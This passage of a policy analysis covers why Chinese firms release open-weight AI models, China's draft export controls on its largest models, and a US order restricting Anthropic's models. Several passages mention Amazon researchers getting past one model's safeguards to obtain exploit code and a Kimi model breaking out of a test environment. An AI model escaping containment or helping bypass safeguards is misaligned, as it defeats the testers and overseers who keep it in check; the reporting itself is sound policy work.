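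Alibaba's quick change of course is better evidence. When one company gives away a model nearly as good as the best, its rivals find it harder to charge for theirs, and they lose developers if they keep their weights closed. This competition helps explain why so many companies publish weights at the same time, but not why the first ones did.

### Encouragement from the state

Chinese policy has favoured open source for more than a decade. The State Council, China's cabinet, encouraged open and collaborative innovation in its 2015 "Internet Plus" plan. In its 2025 "AI Plus" opinions, it called for "a thriving open-source ecosystem", in the translation that Jin and colleagues use. The House committees quote it as wanting that ecosystem to have "international influence". Xi Jinping endorsed open-source development again when he opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026.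 The Beijing Municipal Government also promoted K3, publishing *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) two days after Moonshot introduced the model.

None of this shows that officials told companies to release their weights. The Five-Year Plan for 2021 to 2025 already encouraged open-source communities, yet Moonshot and Baidu both began with closed models. Moonshot started releasing weights after a commercial disappointment, and Baidu did so after DeepSeek's success. Jin and colleagues note that the Chinese and US governments both had policies in favour of open-source AI before the United States tightened its chip controls.

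State funding probably matters more than official slogans. The House committees say that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help leading developers bear heavy losses. This support makes it easier to give models away, though it would also help a company that kept its models closed. Stanford HAI judges that government support has played a substantial role but is not the only cause, and that the support may not continue.

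### What the chip controls can explain

Jin and colleagues tried to measure whether American restrictions pushed Chinese developers towards open models. They studied four events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, the chip export controls of October 2022, the wider controls of October 2023 and a further tightening in December 2024. They counted how often developers on GitHub, a site for sharing software, "forked" a project (copied it into their own account to work on it) in the weeks around each event.

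They compared language-model projects with other projects, and compared activity they linked to China with activity they linked to the United States. Making both comparisons removes changes that affect all Chinese activity, such as a public holiday, and changes that affect language-model projects equally in both countries. After the events, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project in the Chinese group and by 0.012 in the American one. The difference was largest around the controls that directly limited access to advanced chips.

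The study's exact figures are hard to trust because of how it assigns activity to countries. Jin and colleagues did not know where the developers were, so they counted all activity up to hour 17 of the day as Chinese and the rest as American. This gives the Chinese group eighteen of the day's twenty-four hours. If the timestamps are in Universal Time, as GitHub's public records are, that group includes the European working day and the American morning. A group that covers more activity will also show a bigger rise in absolute numbers when everyone becomes more active, though this probably doesn't explain a twelvefold difference.

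DeepSeek's release of V3 within five weeks of the December 2024 controls may also have affected the counts, because a prominent Chinese model would have drawn Chinese developers to language-model projects even without the controls. The comparison with other software can't remove this effect, because it is specific to language models in one country.

Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese researchers published more on saving computing power after October 2022, relative to American researchers. The study counted these papers rather than measuring their share of all AI papers, so some of the increase may reflect the growth of Chinese AI research.

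At most, the results show that developers who were probably Chinese took more interest in language-model projects, many of them American, around the time of the restrictions. A fork is something a user does with published software, so it can't show why a company decided to publish. Jin and colleagues describe an association and do not claim that the controls caused Chinese openness.

Export controls make chips scarce for Chinese companies, which limits how many customers they can serve and makes it more attractive to let others run their models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in The Korea Times, argues that denying Chinese companies advanced hardware "degrades their ability to directly serve AI to global publics". If he is right, the controls protect American companies' sales of hosted AI but also give Chinese companies a reason to release their weights. The controls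 cannot be the whole explanation, because Meta and Mistral released weights without facing them.

### A strategy of dependence?

The House committees find that open-weight distribution is "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence" and that Chinese developers have begun to benefit from it. They compare the models to Huawei's network equipment and DJI's drones, which Americans bought because they were cheap and good, and which proved costly to replace. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese company. The committees add that researchers at a Chinese state academy have described an approach that combines cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

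Moonshot gives a different account. According to the state-owned Global Times' *China's Moonshot AI open-sources key infrastructure technologies behind Kimi K3*, the company says that open weights make AI easier to obtain and give users more control over their data, and that advanced AI develops best in a broad, open ecosystem. A company can be expected to say this about a product it is promoting, so Moonshot's conduct is more informative. It kept K3 free for researchers and for companies' internal use, where it could have earned little, but required an agreement from the cloud companies that could bring in substantial revenue.

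That conduct also fits the committees' account, since a strategy of creating dependence would begin with free products and charge for them later. But the companies have not behaved as if they were following one plan. Alibaba held back its best models while Moonshot gave its own away. In October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce proposed licences for exporting the largest models. The committees treat possible limits on foreign access as a further danger of dependence, but the limits could equally be a sign that officials had not settled on a policy.

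Downloaded weights are also a weak means of control because nobody can withdraw them, though replacing a model inside a complicated product can take months. Most likely, companies began releasing weights for their own reasons, and the state supports the practice and hopes to benefit from it. The committees have shown that Beijing wants influence through open models, but not that it directed their release.

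### The pressure to close

Publishing weights is an expensive way to find customers. Moonshot raised $2 billion in May 2026 at a valuation above $20 billion, although its annual recurring revenue had only just passed $100 million in early March. Investors at that valuation expect revenue to grow quickly. Interconnected expects Moonshot to go public soon, as Zhipu and MiniMax already have. Public shareholders may be less patient than private backers when competitors earn money from a company's free model.

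Companies can keep their best models for their own service, as Alibaba has done, or publish the weights and charge other hosts. Moonshot has chosen to charge. It has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3-related services, according to a Reuters report relayed in Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*. The talks were at an early stage and had produced no agreement when Reuters reported on them. Outlook Business reports that smaller cloud companies have accepted similar terms.

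Such deals may weaken price competition between hosts of the same model, one of the main benefits of open weights for buyers. On the day of the release, Willison found seven providers offering K3 through OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. One day's prices are weak evidence, but a host that owes Moonshot a large share of its revenue has less room to undercut it. Customers of a host may also face stricter terms than people who download a model. The American data company Databricks forbids its customers to use Kimi models or their outputs to build competing models, a ban the K3 licence does not contain.

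Charging other hosts also exposes Moonshot to American law. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who doubts that courts would let the government ban downloads of published weights, because the law may exempt them as transfers of information. The government can more easily block a contract between Moonshot and an American cloud company, because that is an ordinary business transaction. If it did, Moonshot would lose income that helps pay for its open releases, but American companies could still run K3 internally without a contract.

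## China's draft export controls on its own largest models

Moonshot and Alibaba already have commercial reasons to keep their best weights private or to charge for them. In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed a rule that would also require companies to get a licence before sending the weights of their largest or best models abroad, although officials say that licences for open releases will be nearly automatic.

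商务部 (2026) (China's Ministry of Commerce, or MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48 on 16 October. It proposes 40 additions to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The additions are still a draft, but the announcement also imposed, with immediate effect, a temporary duty to register exports of the same technologies.

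### Prohibited and licensed exports

The catalogue dates from 2001. When 商务部 (2025) revised it in July 2025, it explained that companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. They can export any others freely after registering the contract. The new draft would prohibit 14 technologies and restrict 26. Six of the prohibited technologies and 17 of the restricted ones relate to AI, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

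Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) shows that the prohibited AI entries mostly concern sensitive uses and data. None would prohibit a model because of its size. One entry covers AI that writes malicious code and alters it to escape detection, if it performs well enough and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Another covers high-performance agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, when they serve those same kinds of systems. A third covers models that a company trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, and then offered as a service.

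The restricted list includes the largest and best language models, AI tools that find software vulnerabilities, some chip designs, technology for linking more than 10,000 AI chips, and translation between Chinese and the country's minority languages. It also includes models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that a company could therefore need a licence to export a model even if the data never left China. The draft makes an exception if important data make up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the developer meets several safety conditions, or if anyone can lawfully obtain the important data.

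For the largest models, the draft would require a licence to export the finished weights, important checkpoints, source code, architecture designs and methods for making the model more efficient to train or use.

### Registration, and the Manus precedent

Since 16 October, companies have had to register with MOFCOM before exporting any of the 40 technologies. The requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect, and it covers exports that were already under way. Companies must report the recipient, the destination country, the purpose and the value of each export.

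MOFCOM says that registration, which is not a licence, is meant to help it learn how much demand there is for such exports and guard against possible risks. Its question-and-answer statement is reprinted in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The ministry leaves exporters to judge for themselves whether a technology must be registered. ChinaTalk knows of no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with a temporary registration system, and expects the ministry to use the records when it decides what to license.

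A company must register when it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, when it authorises someone abroad to use it, or when a foreign entity takes control of the technology or its owner. MOFCOM can add cases. The announcement does not mention online publication, though an open licence arguably authorises foreign use. The registration form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk suggests may refer to open releases.

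The rule on foreign control follows the case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents and had moved to Singapore. Meta signed a deal to buy it in December 2025. MOFCOM examined the deal, and then the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, led a security review that reversed it. ChinaTalk argues that a similar sale would in future need an export licence, and that a company could not avoid this by moving abroad first. For now, the parties would have to register such a sale under Announcement No. 48, though officials could presumably still use the investment review that stopped Meta.

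The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. A final catalogue had probably not appeared by early December. On 1 December, *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), a note from the Korean law firm Yulchon, said the final scope was still to be settled. Two days later, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still called the amendment a proposal.

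The ministry may take much longer, since it published an earlier draft revision in late 2022 and the final version only on 21 December 2023. *因时而变* (段, 鲁 and colleagues, 2024), written by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, found that the ministry had narrowed or clarified some entries on new technologies after companies commented. The AI thresholds in the current draft could change in the same way.

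### Three tests for a controlled model

A large model would need an export licence if it met any one of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it is at a "global leading level", which the draft defines as a place in the world's top ten.

No Chinese model is known to meet the first test, which uses the same compute threshold as several American rules. As of 20 October 2026, the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of that threshold, according to Epoch AI estimates cited by ChinaTalk.

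A standard approximation shows how far below the threshold a large model can be. For each token of training text, a model performs about six operations per active parameter: two to make its prediction and four to work out how its weights should change. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × active parameters × training tokens. For a mixture-of-experts model with 50 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens, this gives

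6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is 9% of the threshold, and the developer would need to train on about 333 trillion tokens to reach it. The calculation excludes the model's inactive parameters. If a model had 2 trillion parameters and used all of them for every token, training on the same 30 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well above the threshold. A test based only on compute would therefore miss most of the large models that Chinese companies build.

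The second test covers some of them. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion parameters at a time, so Moonshot would have had to train it on some 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. But its total of 2.8 trillion parameters makes it a controlled model. ChinaTalk finds only three other Chinese models above 2 trillion since mid-2024: Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.8. DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.AI have models near or above one trillion parameters and might cross the line with their next releases or choose to stay just under it.

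A one-trillion-parameter model could still need a licence under the third test, which concerns its ranking. Akin reports that the test uses the ranking at the time of export. According to ChinaTalk, the draft refers to public evaluations by major testing organisations and large industrial platforms. These evaluations can cover overall performance, specialised skills, safety, training efficiency, the number of calls a model receives worldwide, or something else. The draft does not say whose rankings count, and published rankings often disagree.

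This makes the third test the hardest to predict. A cheap model of moderate ability could enter a top ten through heavy use; Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, for example, surged briefly on OpenRouter. A new model has no ranking until people have tested or used it, so a developer that published weights on launch day might avoid the third test, while one that opened an API first, as Moonshot did with K3, might not.

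### Services, published technology and open releases

MOFCOM says the main question is whether restricted technology leaves China. A foreign customer who sends requests to a model in China receives answers but not the technology. The ministry's statement implies the following treatment for a model that meets one of the three tests.

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Serves foreign users through an API, an app or a website | Outside the controls |
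| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Outside the controls |
| Runs the model in its own cloud abroad | An export, for which a near-automatic licence may be available |
| Gives the weights to a foreign customer to run | An export that needs a licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | An export, for which a near-automatic licence is proposed |
| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

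The line between a service and an export is not always clear. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that a company could still export controlled technology if it gave customers technical documents or model files along with API access. They also note that MOFCOM has not defined a "lightweight" version. A company also exports its model if it copies it to its own servers in another country, even if it keeps full control of it. This matters to Chinese developers that have too few chips at home and rent or build capacity abroad.

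The exclusion for public technology protects people who already use Chinese models. Kimi K3's weights were on the internet before the draft appeared, so the proposed licence requirement would not apply to them. It would still apply to the parts of K3 that Moonshot has kept private, and to new models until their developers publish them. ChinaTalk suggests that companies therefore have a reason to rush to release their largest models before the rule becomes final.

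The effect on new open releases depends largely on how MOFCOM handles the proposed licence. The ministry promises "automatic licensing" and other help for companies that release AI technology as open source, and Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* adds that exports could go ahead upon registration. But MOFCOM says only that this will "basically" be the case. If developers need a licence, the authorities that issue it could also delay or refuse it. MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology oversee the system, and ChinaTalk notes that both provincial and central authorities have a say in licensing.

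Akin notes that officials have not released all the details of these measures. MOFCOM's statement lists no grounds for refusing a licence for an open release and sets no deadline for a decision. It also does not specify what counts as open source. Officials could treat a release like Kimi K3, whose licence requires large resellers to sign an agreement with Moonshot, as open source or as ordinary commercial licensing, and approval would be less certain in the second case.

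The near-automatic licence applies only to restricted technologies. If a model fell under the prohibited entry on malicious code, its developer could not get a licence to publish it.

### How Chinese companies responded

Open releases continued at first. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a media account of the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and licensing to foreign users. The Hong Kong news service 經濟通 relayed the report in *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026). The report does not identify the models, and Yuyuan Tantian was trying to show that the rules were not a general restriction, but it is the best available evidence that registration did not stop releases. MiniMax's shares rose almost 17% that Friday and Zhipu's more than 8%, according to *大陸兩大AI模型 開放海外授權* on the Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網.

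In November, Ding and Anderson of Bloomberg reported that Chinese developers were becoming more cautious. Alibaba had presented the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. Tencent had reduced the offensive cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both companies' models had also become better at cyber defence.

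Ding and Anderson connect these decisions to the draft mainly through their timing, and they don't quote any of the three companies giving the draft as the reason. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, gave a different reason at an event in Hong Kong that month, saying that models' cyber skills, and soon their biological ones, would become good enough to do real harm.

The draft still gives Tencent and Moonshot a plausible motive. A model that can write and disguise malicious code risks falling under the prohibition, and removing that ability is a way to keep the model exportable. But Moonshot had another motive, because government testers had found Kimi K3's safeguards weak and the model had broken out of a test environment at AISI. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing material on cyberattacks from training is cost-effective but cannot eliminate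 the risk.

Alibaba's decision is harder to attribute to the draft, because the company already kept some of its strongest models closed and sold access to them through its cloud. The draft might have strengthened this preference, since selling access needs no export licence. But if Alibaba wanted to publish the weights, it could apply for the near-automatic licence.

Companies knew about the draft rules before the public did, so the order of events does not show whether the rules influenced what they did. Yuyuan Tantian reports that officials began preparing the draft in the first half of 2026 and consulted leading companies. Z.AI reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about vulnerabilities before it published the weights in August. It may have been preparing for the new rules, or responding to the same worries about cyberattacks that led American companies to limit access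 to their models.

### Protecting know-how, controlling dangers or gaining leverage

China's government has several possible reasons for the draft, and they fit different parts of it.

The controls on large models seem mostly meant to protect know-how. They cover source code, architecture designs and training methods, which a foreign company could use to build competing products. ChinaTalk also places them among the rules that seem mainly to concern intellectual property. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, says in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that regular changes to the catalogue help keep advanced Chinese technologies from being "cherry-picked" by foreigners. Global Times' *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management* complains that American investment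 rules have led some funds to demand that Chinese companies leave China, and cites an AI video company that moved its whole team and technology from Shenzhen to the United States. The registration rule on foreign control is aimed at cases like this.

The draft protects know-how but offers easy licences for publishing weights, which reveal a good deal of it. A developer that publishes weights usually keeps its training data and code to itself, and it remains a Chinese company that can build the next model. If the company were sold abroad, China could lose the team as well as the know-how. The draft is consistent with a government that accepts revealing some know-how through published weights because open models win foreign users, but wants to prevent the sale of its AI developers abroad.

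MOFCOM's own explanation emphasises danger more. The ministry warns that malicious actors could use AI-generated code against critical infrastructure and says that AI must stay under human control. The draft's prohibited entry on malicious code supports this explanation, as does a proposed ban in its biomedical part on exporting methods for making pathogens more dangerous. Ding and Anderson also report that hackers recently used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries, according to researchers at the security company CrowdStrike.

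The three tests for large models are poorly suited to this purpose. A model can be good at cyberattacks without having 2 trillion parameters, and no DeepSeek model is that large. The treatment of open releases suits the purpose even less. A company would need an ordinary licence to give its weights to one known foreign customer, but could get a licence almost automatically to give them to everyone in the world. If officials mainly feared misuse, they would be stricter about publication. They could still use the licence to stop a particular release they considered dangerous, but MOFCOM did not say in its statement that they would test models for danger before granting it.

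Some observers think Beijing wants leverage over foreign users. In recent years, the catalogue has mostly gained technologies in which China dominates world production, such as rare-earth processing and the manufacture of magnets and battery materials. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules* argues that officials are looking for new sources of pressure because other countries are working to reduce their dependence on Chinese rare earths. It cites the controls on tunnel-boring machines that MOFCOM announced three days after the AI draft, and says they affect India most. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, the columnist Thorbecke thinks Beijing is showing that it can shut off the supply of open models, without doing so now.

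A MOFCOM official said in September 2026 that Chinese models had passed 10 billion downloads worldwide, according to the Chinese outlet 羊城派's *商务部：中国的人工智能大模型全球累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). That is almost nine times the total that Lambert and Brand counted for Chinese language models up to March, so the ministry must be counting differently or more widely. MOFCOM also promises easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China promotes, and it could also make exports harder for others.

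Models would give Beijing less leverage over other countries than rare earths do. Factories use up rare earths and must buy more, whereas Beijing cannot withdraw weights that have already been downloaded and could only withhold future models. This would hurt most where users need the newest version and have no good alternative, but it would also push foreign users, whom Chinese companies gave their models away to win, towards American or European developers. The generous terms for open releases suggest that officials do not want to lose those users at present, but they would have the legal power to withhold individual new models if they changed their minds.

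## The US order on Anthropic's models and the exemption for published weights

On 12 June 2026, four months before China published its draft, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to let any foreign person use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5 without a licence. The order came with no notice, and by that night nobody could use Fable 5. It took effect so quickly because the models were closed and Anthropic could switch them off. The Commerce Department has no comparable power over a model whose weights are already on the internet, because US export rules generally exempt published technology.

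### The letter and the shutdown

Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company offered Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, to the public. It offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence under the order to transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". This included "deemed exports", the legal term for sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

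The government acted after Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives two accounts of what followed. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, called the flaw grave and said that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them too. It later reported that several less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, had found the same vulnerabilities and reproduced the exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. If the results are correct, the government restricted Fable 5 over a capability that was also available in a Chinese model anyone could download.

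The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The programmer Willison (2026) was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute. The script stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived.

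Commerce restored access in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also refuses harmless requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic did not keep its commitments.

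### Is using a hosted model an export?

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. BIS does not have to publish the letter or consult anyone outside government first. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the Anthropic order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The Anthropic letter was new in covering every foreigner in the world. BIS often sends such letters about chips bound for China, but those usually name particular recipients, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains. In April 2025, for example, BIS used one to stop Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence.

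Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds that Lutnick gave. The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is section 744.22 of BIS's Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which allows a licence requirement when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground is an odd basis for this order, which also applied to Canadians.

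Neither ground settles whether someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an export. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have been trying to control: the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model. The weights fit the export rules best, but they never left the servers, so controlling them would have affected only Anthropic's foreign staff. Some answers might count as controlled technology, for instance if they contained information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. This could justify blocking those answers, but it is a weaker reason to block all foreign use. Access to the running model is the hardest of the three to describe as an export.

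Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects mainly that the user receives an answer and never sees the weights, architecture or source code. BIS itself wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Commerce could reply that foreign companies can distil a model by questioning it on a large scale, and so eventually gain much of the technology. But the rules on deemed exports leave out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should count for more than the possibility of reconstruction.

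BIS also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions were still on the BIS website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it. The critics have the better legal argument, though Commerce's is at least plausible.

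Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. A week later Commerce withdrew the controls that Legion was challenging. The weakness of the legal case for the order had made little difference, because Anthropic complied within hours and objected afterwards.

### Why published weights are exempt

The regulations that Lutnick used give Commerce much less power over weights that someone has already published. The exemption works in four steps:

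1. The EAR require licences only for items that are "subject to the EAR".
2. Section 734.3(b)(3) removes published technology and software from that category.
3. Section 734.7 defines unclassified technology or software as published when the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on a public website is one of the ways the section lists.
4. Weights that anyone can download and share meet this definition, so nobody needs a licence under the EAR to send them abroad or give them to a foreign colleague.

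The exemption applies regardless of how dangerous the technology is. In most cases it also covers a developer's first release, because posting the weights publishes them.

The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic might itself have used section 734.7, since Fable 5 was widely available. This seems doubtful, because Anthropic had not published the model's weights, and public access to a service does not make the technology behind it public.

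Some open-weight licences are harder to classify. A government lawyer could argue that Moonshot's terms for large resellers of Kimi K3 restrict further distribution. The counterargument is that anyone can still download the files. A licence that let people download a model but not pass it on would be a clearer restriction.

Commerce could narrow the exemption by changing its own regulation to add the weights of advanced models to the exceptions in section 734.7. That section already keeps certain published encryption software under the EAR, as well as files for 3D-printing guns when someone posts them online. Commerce could also try to stop a release by sending the developer a private letter while the weights were still unpublished and therefore subject to the EAR. The developer might answer that publication is exempt, and no court has settled whether such a letter would work.

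A new exception would not automatically cover foreign models, because the EAR apply to foreign-made items only if they have some connection to the United States, such as being made with American technology. Commerce would also have to defend the exception under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

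The US government could also try to restrict foreign weights through sanctions law. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block many dealings with foreigners, but its Berman Amendment protects the exchange of "informational materials". That protection is probably the strongest legal argument against a ban on downloading foreign weights. The export-control statute has no such clause, which makes section 734.7 more important.

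### From monitoring to the AI Diffusion rule

Two earlier administrative decisions had also left published weights unrestricted. President Biden's 2023 order on AI asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within Commerce, to study open weights. In its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk and found too little evidence to justify restrictions at that time. It advised the government to collect and regularly assess evidence of the risks and be ready to act if they grew, and it did not rule out later restrictions on more capable models.

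In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion rule, best known for its limits on chip exports. The rule also added a category to the export control list, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same compute threshold that China later put in its draft. Exporters would need a licence to send such weights almost anywhere, and Commerce would normally refuse licences for countries outside a short list of allies. Published weights were exempt because Commerce judged that, for the time being, the benefits of publication outweighed the risks.

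The rule was therefore stricter about transferring a model to one customer than about publishing it, as China's draft would later be. The American exemption made sense for protecting secrets, because a published model has none left to steal, but it did much less to prevent misuse.

The Diffusion rule could also bring weights trained abroad under US jurisdiction if the developer had used a facility built around American AI chips. A Chinese company could in principle have needed an American licence to transfer its own closed model to another country, but publishing the weights would have exempted them.

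Commerce announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, but National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* found that the department had only issued a press release and told officials not to enforce it. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in July 2026, although many accounts treat it as repealed. Commerce wrote in its regulatory plan that a replacement "will formally rescind" the old rule. Until that happens, officials could resume enforcing the controls on closed weights without writing a new rule. Those controls would have been a poor substitute for the June letter, however, because customers who use a model through an API never receive its weights.

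### The encryption precedent

Opponents of controls on weights often cite the US attempt in the 1990s to restrict the export of strong encryption. Until late 1996 the State Department controlled most encryption software as a munition. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years without bringing charges. In 1995 MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, which people could legally export and scan back into a computer.

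Daniel Bernstein, then a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program and a paper about it. In 1999 a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that encryption source code could be protected speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on it. The court then withdrew the ruling so a larger panel could rehear the case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and sent the case back to a lower court. The government had won a similar case, *Karn v. Department of State*, in 1996.

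In January 2000, before the courts had settled the matter, the Commerce Department let people publish encryption source code without a licence as long as they notified the government. The government largely gave up controlling published source code, partly because the courts might have forced it to. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* concludes from this period that governments can control intangible code, but that is true only of code that its owner keeps private.

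Model weights resemble encryption software in that people can copy them for almost nothing, and one country's controls don't apply to versions developed abroad. In the 1990s, American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors who sold strong encryption freely. Opponents of restrictions on open weights now make the same argument about China.

The comparison is weaker on speech. The court in *Junger* relied on the fact that programmers read and write source code to communicate. People don't read a model's weights to learn what its author thinks, although researchers do study them. Courts have also allowed the government to regulate what code does, even when the code is partly expressive. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs.

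Encryption was also much cheaper to produce. One skilled person could write a good program on an ordinary computer, so a government had no realistic way to stop it before publication. Training a leading model takes a large company and thousands of specialised chips, and governments know most of the few companies that can do it. Restricting the release of weights is therefore more practical than restricting encryption was, but only for a government with authority over the developer.

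Published technology is also exempt under international export rules. Through the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, 42 states coordinate their export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Its general notes on technology and software exempt anything "in the public domain", meaning available without restrictions on further distribution. Copyright alone does not count as such a restriction. Members can adopt stricter rules at home, but they change the common lists by consensus. The United States and Russia are members. China, which produces the strongest published weights, is not, so even a unanimous decision to control such weights would not bind it.

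### Where controls can still work

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues mainly that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The main candidates are the period before publication, the hardware that trains and runs models, and the services that host them.

Before a model's weights are published, a government can deal with one known company that holds the only legitimate copies. The government could require safety tests, delay the release or forbid it. But a Just Security article on blanket software bans points out that requiring the developer to check who receives the model would end open access. It also argues that export controls do little about misuse inside the United States. Another Just Security article warns, as Hedlin does, that restrictions on American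 open models would send foreign users to Chinese ones.

A government could require developers to reduce risks before release without banning open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban a terrible idea but argues that developers of both open and closed models should reduce foreseeable risks. This would avoid the worst effects on competition, but it would work only where a government has power over the developer.

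The United States has more reach abroad through hardware, because it can limit the supply of advanced chips to foreign developers. It has also started to attach conditions about weights to chip sales. Under a January 2026 rule, the Commerce Department reviews exports of Nvidia's H200-class chips to China case by case, and cloud companies that receive them must promise not to transfer the weights of models trained on the chips. It is unclear how the department would check compliance once the chips were in China.

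Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, proposes building controls into chips that would prove what kind of work the chips are doing and limit unapproved work. This would allow wide distribution of weights while keeping some oversight of how people run them. But chips without these controls are already widely used, and smaller models run on ordinary computers. Gomes also reports that smugglers moved at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Hardware controls are most useful against the largest models, such as Kimi K3, because most users rely on a company to run them.

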